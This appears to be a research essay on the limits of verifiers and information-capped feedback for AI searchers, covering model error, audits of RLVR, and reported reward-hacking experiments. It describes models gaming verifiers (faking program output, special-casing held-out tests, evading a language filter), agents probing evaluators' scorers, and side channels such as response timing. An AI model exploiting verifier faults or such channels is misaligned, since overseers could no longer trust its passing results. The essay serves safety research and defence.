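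Like the earlier proofs, this one assumes that the explorer has no other source of information about the validation records, but a language model may have been trained on a public dataset that contains them. Bertran and colleagues didn't let the explorers use pretrained models on ImageNet, but Claude itself may still have memorized some of the data.

If one-bit feedback ("better" or "not better") is enough to guide an honest search, then in a safety check it may also be enough to guide a searcher towards a proposal that exploits a fault in the verifier's world model. Counting histories doesn't prevent this, because the guarantee covers only the distribution the validation records came from.

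One of the eight tasks was to predict, from a 2018 US survey, whether a person earned more than $50,000. The final model was right on 81.9 percent of the validation records, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. That margin applies to other people drawn from the same 2018 survey population, not to people in 2026.

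## Sampling error and systematic model error

All the mechanisms described so far keep a verifier's answers close to those it would give with unlimited data from the same source, even if those answers would be wrong.

For any proposal, a verifier's error is the sum of two gaps:

measured score − true score = (measured score − long-run score) + (long-run score − true score)

The long-run score is the average that the world model would give over an unlimited number of simulated runs. The measured score differs from it because of sampling error and any noise the engineer adds. The systematic model error is the gap between the long-run score and the true score.

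Statisticians who work with simulators already separate sampling error from systematic model error. *Calibration of Complex Computer Simulators using Likelihood Emulation* (2014) considers a simulator whose runs succeed or fail at random, so users can only estimate its success probability from repeated runs. The paper adds a "discrepancy" term for the difference between the simulator's success probability and the real one.

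The transfer theorem limits only the gap between the measured score and the long-run score on the distribution that the records came from. Jung and colleagues prove it for every distribution, so it holds for a simulator with unrealistic physics as well as for a perfect one. If carmakers in a dry country and a rainy country use the same simulator, the theorem gives both the same margin of error.

### A simulator without wet roads

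Suppose a driving simulator contains only dry roads, where a controller crashes on 0.1 percent of journeys. In reality, a fifth of journeys are on wet roads, where it crashes on 14.6 percent of journeys. Its true crash rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 14.6 = 3 percent.

The measured crash rate will usually be between 0.04 and 0.16 percent with 10,000 simulated journeys, and between 0.094 and 0.106 percent with a million. The extra journeys make the engineer more confident in a figure that is too low by a factor of 30.

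Adding noise doesn't help either. If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the reported rate still averages 0.1 percent. About one answer in 540 would be 3 percent or higher by chance, but the searcher would have no reason to believe it over the others.

Real journeys provide information about the missing rain. In 100 real journeys, the controller would crash at least once with 95 percent probability, compared with 10 percent if the simulator were right. Simply pooling the real and simulated data would hide this difference, because three crashes in 100 real journeys and 1,000 in a million simulated ones give a combined rate of 0.1003 percent, almost the same as the simulated rate of 0.1 percent. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) makes the same point about training robots, where mixing simulated and real data fails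 if the simulator is severely biased.

A better method is to repeat each real trial in the simulator and use the average difference between the paired results to correct the estimate from the large simulated sample. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with SureSim, which reduced the number of physical robot trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25 percent. The saving is modest because the small number of real trials limits the precision of the correction.

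### Noise and the choice of proposal

Zero-mean noise also doesn't change how proposals rank by expected score. If proposal *i* has a long-run score of *m*<sub>i</sub> and the verifier adds noise *z*<sub>i</sub>, the expected answer is still *m*<sub>i</sub>. The proposal that the world model rates highest therefore still has the highest expected score, even if that score comes from a fault in the model.

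Suppose the engineer also tests a more cautious controller. It brakes early, so other cars sometimes hit it from behind, and its crash rate is 0.2 percent in the simulator and 0.3 percent in reality. The simulator rates the original controller as safer, although it is actually ten times as dangerous. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 points on each score, a searcher that compares one answer for each controller picks the dangerous one 76 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of one point, it does so 53 percent of the time. If it can average a thousand answers for each controller at that noise level, the figure rises to 99 percent.

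Heavy noise lowers the risk here from certainty to 53 percent by making the choice almost random. This helps only if a random proposal is safer than the model's top choice.

Language-model training provides evidence on how random and systematic errors differ. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier accepts or rejects a model's responses, and training makes accepted responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in such verifiers. If the verifier accepts a fraction ρ<sub>+</sub> of incorrect responses and rejects a fraction ρ<sub>−</sub> of correct ones, both at random, then

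average reward = ρ<sub>+</sub> + (1 − ρ<sub>+</sub> − ρ<sub>−</sub>) × *r*

where *r* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. With both error rates at 20 percent, correct responses earn 0.8 on average and incorrect ones 0.2. Training still favours correct responses, but the signal is weaker.

In one reviewed study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of the questions, and a model still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without the errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30 percent. A systematic error did far more damage. When a verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the keyword "python", accuracy ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent.

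The same experiments included an error that occurred only half the time its trigger was present, and the model didn't learn to exploit it. Blind noise can't reproduce this protection, because it would make the verifier reject correct responses as often as the errors it would otherwise accept. Penalising only those errors would require identifying them.

### Three ways to recast model error as sampling error

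An engineer might try to choose the private records so that the transfer theorem covers more of the model's error.

If the private records are the scenarios on which the verifier tests each controller, the guarantee covers overfitting to those scenarios, but not errors in rain if the scenario generator never produces rain.

Recordings of real journeys would include some wet roads. The guarantee would then cover the roads and drivers at the time of recording, but these may change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people driving more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once used to them. They argue that powerful AI systems are likely to create new situations, so engineers should assume that such a shift will occur.

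Suppose engineers use a differentially private algorithm to fit the world model to 100,000 recorded journeys. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so anything a searcher works out from the model is also private with respect to those journeys. The searcher could query the model without limit, or even read its parameters, and the engineers would not need to add more noise.

The guarantee now covers faults caused by peculiarities of the recorded journeys. If the searcher studies the model and picks out a type of situation, the fraction of journeys in which that situation occurs and the model mispredicts it will be about the same in the training data as in new data. But the guarantee is for an average over all journeys. If a situation arises on one journey in 10,000, the model can be wrong about it every time and add only a hundredth of a percentage point to its overall error rate.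 A controller that causes that situation on every journey changes the distribution of journeys, so the guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also doesn't make the model's errors small. Bassily and colleagues' extension to low-sensitivity queries can cover the fitted model's predicted crash rate if no single journey changes it much. The prediction will then be close to the average prediction of models trained the same way on new journeys, but that average will have any fault that all those models share.

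Suppose wet asphalt has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and wet paint 0.2, and paint covers 4 percent of the road. A model that allows only one value might use the average, 0.488, and data from more journeys would only make its estimate of that average more precise. For a car that reaches the paint at 5 metres per second, the model predicts a stop within 2.6 metres, but the car actually needs 6.4 metres.

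Engineers can add a term to the model to represent its discrepancy from reality, and estimate that term from data. According to *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023), this can correct the model's predictions, but the data often aren't enough to separate the discrepancy from the effects of the model's own parameters. A wrong friction value with a large correction may fit the recorded journeys as well as the right value with a small one. The two versions could then make different predictions for a manoeuvre that nobody has recorded.

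**Models drawn from a posterior.** Instead of one world model, engineers could use a posterior, which is a probability distribution over many models, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this because many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. The engineers might draw 1,000 models from the posterior and treat each as one private record. A proposal then becomes an ordinary statistical query, whose value for each record is the probability that the proposal causes harm in that model. The average of this probability over the whole posterior is the proposal's posterior risk.

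The guarantee limits overfitting to the 1,000 sampled models. A searcher can't gain much from a fault that only a few of them have, and the reported risk stays close to the posterior risk.

The accuracy of the posterior risk depends on what the searcher knows. Suppose the posterior describes the engineers' uncertainty correctly, and the searcher knows nothing relevant beyond the same data. Then a proposal with a posterior risk of 2 percent has a 2 percent chance of causing harm, no matter how long the search took. But suppose wet paint is slippery in only 2 percent of the models, and a controller crashes in exactly those models, so its posterior risk is also 2 percent. A searcher that already knows wet paint is slippery can choose this controller knowing that it will crash.

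If none of the models includes a separate friction value for paint, the posterior risk is zero and drawing more models won't change it. Exact posteriors also usually require too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues expect approximations to improve with more computing power, but these approximations would converge on the posterior for the chosen class of models, which may be the wrong class.

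### What a verifier's answers reveal about its errors

An overseer might discover the systematic errors by watching the search closely, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the verifier's answers alone can't guarantee their discovery.

They study a language model in RLVR training with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed verifier that accepts or rejects each response. They assume the verifier accepts every correct response, so its only mistake is accepting incorrect ones. They call each accepted incorrect response a hack. They also treat training as a smooth process that always moves the parameters in the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest.

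Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a response and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The probability of a correct response is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 70 to 80 percent while *q* rises from 30 to 45 percent, correctness falls from 49 to 44 percent, even though the reward has improved.

To find out when *q* grows, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in parameter space. Let *s*<sub>G</sub>, *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>N</sub> be the directions that raise the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share of accepted errors grows exactly when

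(*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>G</sub>) · (*s*<sub>G</sub> − *s*<sub>N</sub>) + *q* |*s*<sub>H</sub> − *s*<sub>G</sub>|² > 0

The part before the plus sign is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also makes the model prefer accepted errors to correct responses. The part after the plus sign is never negative and grows with *q*, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, *q* grows whenever the accepted error is already more likely than the correct response.

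Suppose two training runs use the same prompts, verifier, starting model and random numbers, but every accepted response is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The model gives the same first response in both, the verifier gives the same verdict, and training makes the same update. Every later step also matches, so the two runs produce identical records, including all parameters and gradients. A monitor that uses only these records must raise the alarm equally often in both runs, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The proof also covers adaptive queries to the verifier. Adding noise to the verdicts wouldn't help, because the noise would be the same in both runs.

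Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For any division of the accepted responses into correct and wrong ones, swapping the labels gives a second version that also contains errors and produces the same record. If a monitor judges a particular response correctly in one version, it misjudges that response in the other. Its error probabilities in the two versions therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more.

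An overseer might still hope to make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. But the swap turns those accepted errors into correct responses. An overseer who sees the same record in both versions makes the same change to training, and no change can achieve this goal in both.

This result also applies to common ways of restraining training. A penalty for moving away from a trusted reference model limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change, but not whether it rises or falls. Moya and colleagues tested a different penalty, on the size of the reward gradient, in a small simulation where they could swap the labels. At its strongest setting, this penalty produced selective control less than a quarter of the time under one labelling and never under the other.

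### Correcting the training with audits

An overseer can overcome these limits by obtaining some correct labels from another source. Each label shows whether one accepted response is correct, and Moya and colleagues call this check an audit.

Changing the parameters to make the errors found by audits less likely may also make correct responses less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. Projected audit correction therefore removes the part of the change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance then keeps rising at the same rate as under ordinary training at that point, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

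For their theorem, Moya and colleagues assume that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. If the correction has strength λ and never becomes too weak relative to the share of errors, then after training time *t*

*q*(*t*) ≤ e<sup>−λκt</sup> *q*(0) + (*D*/(4λκ)) × (1 − e<sup>−λκt</sup>)

Here κ measures how effectively the correction acts on accepted errors, and *D* is an upper limit on the pressure that ordinary training exerts towards errors. The starting share of errors fades, but constant pressure can leave a remainder that is smaller when the correction is stronger.

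The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and at least one mistake before it, so if the model copied the hint, the verifier accepted a wrong answer. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of RLVR. The results table gives averages on test prompts over five runs.

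| Training | Correct | Accepted | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 30.5% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| RLVR alone | 2.2% | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 98.9% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 99.5% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 98.4% | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |

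Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection made the model improve sooner. After five rounds, its accuracy on a separate set of prompts was 85 percent, compared with 66 percent without it. But by the end, the simpler correction did at least as well, so most of the benefit came from the audits.

Conditions in the experiment favoured auditing because errors were common from the start and a program could check the true answer perfectly. If only 1 percent of accepted responses were wrong, 72 random audits would have about an even chance of finding at least one error. A safety verifier may need to exclude far rarer errors, and auditing a proposal could mean trying it in the real world. The theorem doesn't cover audits that are systematically wrong.

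### Beyond RLVR

The formula for the growth of *q* depends on how RLVR changes a model's parameters, so it doesn't apply to a searcher that plans or works by trial and error. The limits on detection and identification are much more general. Their proofs require only that the true labels affect nothing the overseer sees, and the limits still hold if the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses.

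They therefore apply to a verifier that uses a world model. If the simulator contains only dry roads, the full history of proposals and verdicts is the same whether real wet roads are safe or deadly. The argument about selective control also applies. An overseer who uses only the verifier's answers to veto some of the passing proposals can't guarantee that the vetoed proposals will be the dangerous ones.

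These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible set of true labels, including implausible ones. Someone who knows that wet paint is slippery can rule out that late braking at crossings is safe, and may catch the error without an audit. Assumptions about the verifier can also help. Cai, Wang and colleagues corrected training by assuming that the verifier makes each kind of mistake at a fixed random rate (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, 2025). That assumption fails when a searcher can trigger a fault at will.

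In each case, the overseer uses knowledge that didn't come from the verifier's answers. Audits, real journeys and a second world model could supply more of it. Without such knowledge, an engineer can still limit what the searcher learns about the verifier's faults. This is possible because the proofs are about what an overseer can infer, not how easily a searcher can find an error that the verifier accepts.

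## Capping the information a flawed verifier gives away

A systematic error in the world model does no harm until someone proposes an action that depends on it. If a searcher starts with no information about the model's errors and the verifier's answers reveal very little, the searcher will probably not find one. The description-length bound can quantify how unlikely this is, and the result is the strongest argument for limiting a searcher's access to a verifier.

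### From datasets to accepted errors

Dwork and colleagues stated the bound for datasets, but their proof doesn't assume that the records are independent, or even that the data consists of records. The proof therefore also works with the unknown set of errors the verifier accepts in place of the dataset.

Suppose engineers believe that their world model has faults but don't know where. Let β be an upper limit on the chance that any one proposal, fixed before the search begins, is an accepted error. The searcher receives *b* bits of feedback and then makes its final proposal. As with datasets, at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> sequences of feedback are possible, so there are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible final proposals. Someone who knew how the searcher worked could list them all without knowing where the model is wrong, and the union bound gives

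Pr(the final proposal is an accepted error) ≤ 2<sup>*b*</sup> × β

If β is one in a million, the chance of finding an accepted error with ten bits of feedback is at most about 0.001. With twenty bits, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Twenty bits can also be enough to find an error. If exactly one of 1,048,576 proposals is an accepted error, and the searcher learns from each answer which half of the remaining proposals contains it, twenty answers identify it.

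This bound is derived from the 2015 theorem and is not a published safety result. The closest published result may be a theorem in *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), which covers sampled test cases. A language model repeatedly rewrites a small program for a graphics processor, and a test program measures the rewritten program's speed on three configurations, such as different input sizes. If the configurations are a random sample, ten rounds of one-bit feedback require about 530 of them to keep the error within a tenth of the range of scores. Three 64-bit scores per round raise the requirement to about 67,000.

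Using more configurations tightens Gallego's bound, but only a better model would lower β, because the fault is in the model that runs the simulated tests.

*VERSE* (2026) uses a similar count for an optimiser that rewrites an agent's harness, the program that gives a language model its tools and instructions. Its bound depends only on the feedback, however much code the optimiser writes. The bound for accepted errors has the same advantage, since it also holds for a far more capable searcher that starts with the same knowledge and receives the same ten bits.

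### How many answers the cap allows

A verifier that answers only pass or fail and stops at the first pass uses the allowance very slowly. As with a pass budget of one, each failure adds only one proposal to the list, so after *k* proposals the chance of an accepted error is at most *k*β. A thousand proposals carry about the same risk as ten bits of unrestricted feedback. Allowing a second pass among the thousand raises the bound to 50 percent, and allowing a third removes the guarantee. When the only errors came from sampling, the engineer could offset the added risk of further passes by testing more scenarios, but more scenarios don't reduce the risk from a fault in the model.

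Counting sequences is too pessimistic for random answers, since some of them give the searcher little information. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, replace the count with a smaller multiplier. This multiplier is the sum, over all possible answers, of the highest probability that any state of the hidden variable gives that answer. An exact pass-fail answer has a multiplier of 1 + 1 = 2. If the verifier reverses a random quarter of its answers, the multiplier is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5.

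The multipliers of successive answers multiply together, even if the searcher chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, and no later computation can increase the product. The inequality holds for any two finite random variables, so the hidden one can be a set of accepted errors. Security researchers use the same quantity. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes the "miracle" theorem, under which an attacker's expected gain grows by at most this multiplier, whatever the attacker's goal. The limit therefore applies to a searcher who needs only one accepted error and doesn't have to learn where all the others are.

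The table shows how many answers a searcher can receive before its final proposal if β is one in a million and the engineers will tolerate a risk of one in a thousand.

| Type of answer | Multiplier per answer | Answers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of failures in 10,000 scenarios | 10,001 | 0 |
| Failure rate rounded to a whole percentage point | 101 | 1 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 9 |
| Score with normal noise | 1.80 | 11 |
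| Pass or fail, with a random quarter reversed | 1.5 | 17 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | None (each proposal adds one to the count) | 1,000 |

The row for normal noise assumes that every true score is within one standard deviation of the noise of some known value. Noise of that size allows only two more answers than an exact pass or fail. The noisy answers can be used only to guide the search, not for the final verdict, because if the final verdict were reversed a quarter of the time, the verifier would pass a quarter of all unsafe proposals.

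### What noise hides

Engineers usually measure the information in a noisy answer by its average. If the scores vary with variance *S* and the verifier adds normal noise with variance *N*, one answer carries at most

½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*) bits

When the noise and the scores have equal variance, the cap is half a bit per answer. When the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the scores, the cap is 0.007 bits, so it takes about 140 answers to give away one bit. By comparison, an exact count of failures in 10,000 scenarios can carry up to 13.3 bits.

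These averages can't replace *b* in the bound. Suppose a verifier revealed twenty bits in one search out of four and nothing in the others. It would reveal five bits per search on average, but if β were one in a million, the searcher could find an accepted error about a quarter of the time. Dwork and colleagues warn about this in general terms, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* rejects average information as a measure of leakage when an attacker sees only a few outputs. For the normal noise in the table, the multiplier of 1.80 corresponds to 0.85 bits per answer, while the average is at most half a bit.

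Averaging repeated answers also reduces the noise. If the searcher submits one controller *m* times and averages the answers, the variance of the noise falls to *N*/*m*. If the noise in a single answer has the same variance as the noise-free answers, the average carries up to one bit after three submissions, two bits after 15 and five bits after 1,023. Asking about different controllers reveals information faster, because forty answers about forty controllers can carry up to twenty bits.

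Storing each answer means that an exact repeat of a query returns the same noisy score and uses none of the allowance. But a trivial change to the controller still brings new noise, and if scores vary smoothly with the settings, averaging over a thousand slightly different controllers works almost as well as averaging a thousand repeats with new noise each time.

The engineer could round every setting to a coarse grid before the check and store one answer for each grid point. A controller that has three settings with 20 levels each has 8,000 possible versions, so the number of answers is limited but still far above the eleven in the table. A neural network has far too many settings for this to help.

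Stored answers are therefore useful, but the verifier also needs a cap on the total information it reveals. It has to keep a single running total across all copies of the searcher and stop answering when it reaches the cap. The same total must include later versions trained on earlier verdicts, because their parameters can retain the old answers.

### What the searcher knows before its first query

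The bound is only as good as β, which depends on what the searcher knows as well as on the world model. The model's faults are fixed, so a probability assigned to them describes someone's uncertainty, and the bound holds only if that uncertainty is the searcher's. As with posterior risk, a searcher that already knows wet paint is slippery can exploit the fault without any feedback.

Gallego's experiments include guesses of this kind. Each search ended with one test on a held-out configuration, which the language model was not supposed to know. The descriptions of three tasks disclosed it by mistake, and some winning programs contained a special branch for that configuration. When Gallego removed the disclosures and reran the searches, all four special branches they had prompted disappeared. In one task, the program's speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times that of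 the starting program.

Secrecy therefore mattered only where the secret was hard to guess. Gallego also found that one model had written a branch for a standard hash width it had not been given, presumably because the width is public knowledge. He concludes that a held-out test from a short public list measures the model's existing knowledge. A world model's faults may also be guessable if they come from common simplifications, such as using one friction value for the whole road.

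A searcher trained on the same data as the world model can also exploit the model's faults without having identified them. Suppose 1 percent of a searcher's proposals are unsafe and the verifier misses 1 percent of unsafe proposals. If their mistakes are independent, the verifier accepts an unsafe proposal once in every 10,000 proposals. If both learned from journeys that contained no wet crossings, both may wrongly classify late braking at a wet crossing as safe. In the worst case, the verifier misses every unsafe proposal the searcher makes, and the rate is one in 100.

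### Faults near good-looking proposals

The bound also requires every possible proposal to have a chance of at most β. An average over all proposals is not enough.

Suppose one in a million possible controllers is an accepted error, and all of these errors are among the one in 10,000 controllers that appear to combine a fast journey with short stops. Within that group, one controller in 100 is an accepted error. A searcher looking for a good controller will search within that group, so the relevant β is 0.01. Six bits of feedback raise the bound to 64 percent, and seven raise it above 100 percent, where it is useless.

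We have good reason to expect such clusters. A controller can score unusually well because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and overestimates account for more of the best scores when real improvements are rare.

An engineer could try to measure β by auditing randomly chosen proposals, but showing with 95 percent confidence that β is below one in a million takes about three million audits without an error. Even then, the bound applies only to the average error rate for the kind of proposals audited, and a searcher may concentrate on a different kind.

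A search can produce a fault without looking for it, as happened with one of Gallego's programs, which multiplied numbers of the kind used in cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared part of the program, making the program 2.1 times as fast in the mode that the tests measured. In the held-out mode, the processor had to use that part many more times at once and ran out of fast storage, so the program ran at about a third of its original speed. The model never mentioned the held-out mode in its written reasoning over ten rounds.

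Across 22 tasks and three language models, 53 searches clearly sped up programs on the measured configurations, but 16 of those gains did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Gallego attributes nine of the failures to programs tuned for the measured configurations, three to strategies that suited only the measured data, and two to wrong results on cases the search never ran. In the other two, the hardware left no room for improvement. The 30 percent failure rate is uncertain because all the tests ran on one type of chip, with one search per model and task. The mechanism is clearer than the rate, since an untested case can get worse when the feedback does not measure it.

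### Channels outside the account

The ten-bit allowance covers everything the searcher can observe. If the verifier's response time varies between 0 and 1,000 milliseconds and the searcher can measure it to the nearest millisecond, one response can carry almost ten bits even if it is only the word "fail". The verifier can avoid this by sending every answer after the same delay. Error messages, log files and memory use need similar treatment. If an engineer reads the full simulation results and then advises the searcher, the information in that advice also counts toward the allowance.

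These leaks would matter even if the searcher found them by accident, but some AI agents look for information about their evaluators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. A limit on answers therefore needs ordinary computer security as well, and the calculation can't detect a failure of that security.

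### Selection without learning

A searcher can also submit an accepted error by luck. Suppose it proposes controllers at random and learns nothing from failures. One proposal in 1,000 is good and passes, one in 10,000 is an accepted error, and the verifier correctly rejects the rest. The share of passing proposals that are unsafe is

0.0001/(0.001 + 0.0001) = 1/11, or about 9 percent

Secrecy does not change this figure, because the searcher uses no information about the verifier. The searcher needs 909 proposals on average to get a pass. With β at one in 10,000, the bound *k*β for 909 proposals is also about 9 percent, so in this case blind search already comes close to the worst result that a pass-fail verifier with one pass allows.

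Limiting the number of proposals reduces both good and bad passes. If the verifier stops after 100 proposals, it has about a 9.5 percent chance of passing a good controller and about a 0.95 percent chance of passing a bad one. The engineers approve fewer unsafe controllers mainly because they approve fewer controllers overall. One in eleven of the controllers that pass is still unsafe.

The share of passes that are unsafe rises on harder problems. If only one proposal in 100,000 is good and the verifier still accepts errors at the same rate, 91 percent of passes are unsafe. The verifier would then be least reliable on the problems where people most need an AI system's help.

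In the original example, the engineers would have to reduce accepted errors from one proposal in 10,000 to one in a million to bring the unsafe share down to about one in a thousand. They could improve the world model or add another check that catches errors the first one misses. A searcher that produced good proposals a hundred times as often would have the same effect, as long as its accepted errors didn't become more common too. Feedback could steer the searcher towards good controllers, so withholding it can sometimes raise the unsafe share.

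### The cost of withholding counterexamples

An honest searcher can do much more with an explanation than with a verdict. The most useful explanation is often a *counterexample*, a case where the proposal fails, such as "at 14 metres per second on scenario 3,112, the car hits a cyclist". A searcher can also use a gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the score moves as each setting changes.

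Naming one of 5,000 scenarios takes 12.3 bits, and a gradient for a controller with three settings takes 96 bits if the verifier reports each part as a 32-bit number. Both exceed the ten-bit allowance. The answers may reveal much less than this about the model's faults, since the searcher could often have predicted part of them, but a guarantee against every searcher has to allow for the full amount unless the engineers can prove a tighter limit.

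Withholding counterexamples can make the search take far longer. Suppose a controller has 20 on-off settings and only one combination is safe. If each counterexample reveals one wrong setting, the searcher needs at most 20 corrections. If it learns only whether the whole controller passes or fails, it has to try about 524,000 combinations on average. Withholding counterexamples also protects a verifier that wrongly accepts one exact combination of settings, because counterexamples could lead the searcher to that combination as quickly as to a safe one.

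A ten-bit cap would therefore rule out the counterexample-guided search that Ammann plans for ARIA's programme.

In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores, which suggests that limiting feedback can sometimes reduce performance very little. However, only the validation feedback was limited. The agents could also measure errors and compute gradients as often as they liked on large training sets, which ranged from 20,000 gene-expression records to 1.28 million ImageNet images. They needed the single bit only to learn whether a model they had already trained was better than the last one.

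A searcher designing a braking controller would need a similar source, such as a practice simulator it can use without limit. If that simulator shares the verifier's faults, the searcher can discover or absorb them without using any of its allowance. If the simulator is very different from the verifier, controllers that do well in the simulator will often fail the real check. The one-bit result therefore applies to braking controllers only if engineers can build a practice simulator that resembles reality more than it resembles the verifier's mistakes.

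Adding noise disrupts an honest searcher less than removing the explanation, because the searcher can still learn from answers that are right on average. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) studies an agent that uses a verifier to test its hypotheses against written feedback. The agent's performance guarantee still holds if the verifier's mistakes average out, but a systematic error of size Δ adds a loss of order √Δ at every step, which does not shrink over time. A searcher exploring the model's faults can also average out noise, so adding noise without a cap slows both searchers.

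Proofs create a more basic conflict, because a searcher has to know what a world model contains to prove that a controller is safe in it. Once the searcher can read the model, it can run the verifier's calculations itself, so limiting the verifier's answers achieves nothing. The bound could still apply with *b* at zero, but β would have to be the chance that a proposal is an accepted error given the full text of the model and everything the searcher knows about the world. That chance might be close to 1 for a controller that brakes late on painted stripes in a model with only one friction value.

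Engineers could keep the model secret by having a separate system on the verifier's side search for the proofs. The proposing system would submit a controller and receive one bit, while the proving system would read the model and try to prove the controller safe. Accepted controllers would still have a proof, but the designer could not learn from the details of a failed one. The proving system would also have to find proofs for controllers that were not designed to be easy to prove safe.

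## Experiments with noisy and query-limited judges

The bounds for a pass budget or an information cap hold for every searcher, so they may be far too pessimistic for an ordinary one. Researchers have trained language models against verifiers with deliberately added errors, and added noise to image classifiers to slow searches for images that the classifiers mislabel. In these experiments, random noise slowed learners and searchers but often didn't stop them.

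### Random mistakes in a verifier

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models to write short Python programs. They scored each program with three unit tests and reversed some of the results at random. In the main experiment, they reversed either all or none of the test results for all the answers to a problem. They made this random choice again each time a problem came up, so no particular error persisted. They then scored the trained models on 90 other problems without reversing any results.

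Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct results. Reversing up to 20 percent of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by about two. Performance dropped sharply when 40 percent or more were reversed. The estimates are imprecise. At 20 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

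Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it, as in Gupta and Joshi's formula. Reversing whole groups with probability *p* multiplies the average signal here by 1 − 2*p*, which is 0.4 at *p* = 0.3. Errors that differ within a group do more harm because training compares the answers to each problem, and these errors can change which answers look best. With 10 percent of results reversed, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed together and 0.854 when each test result was reversed independently, though the second figure comes from only two runs.

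The same factor applies when a learner has found a fault in the verifier. Suppose the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and an engineer then reverses 30 percent of its verdicts in the same way. The signal favouring the wrong answer also falls to 40 percent of its former strength, so training still reinforces that answer. Noise weak enough for a model to learn the task is probably also weak enough for it to learn to exploit the fault. Plesner and colleagues didn't test noise combined with such a fault.

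The researchers did try two verifiers whose mistakes could persist, both language models that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. The trained model's score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. That would happen if the model had learned to exploit the smaller judge, but the researchers did only one run with each judge and didn't identify a particular exploit.

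### Mistakes that a learner can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific faults in a verifier for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small language models, which answered about 20 percent of problems correctly at the start and about 90 percent after training with a perfect verifier.

| Planted fault | Effect on true accuracy |
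|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

The verifier with the fault that let near misses through was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, which left little difference for the models to learn from. The "python" collapse mentioned earlier happened because the models learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output. In the "Certainly" case, they only added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound.

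The verifier's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of how much its errors harmed the models. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it covered only answers on one side of the correct value. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse.

Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. Both learned to evade the rule from pass-or-fail verdicts alone, but each training run supplied 128,000 verdicts. A verifier that stops after ten or even a thousand answers would give a learner much less information.

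Faults that the model rarely triggered at the start usually had less influence. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers became rarer and did no damage. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary training, which reinforces only what the model already produces, but a searcher that deliberately tries unusual proposals is more likely to find a rare fault.

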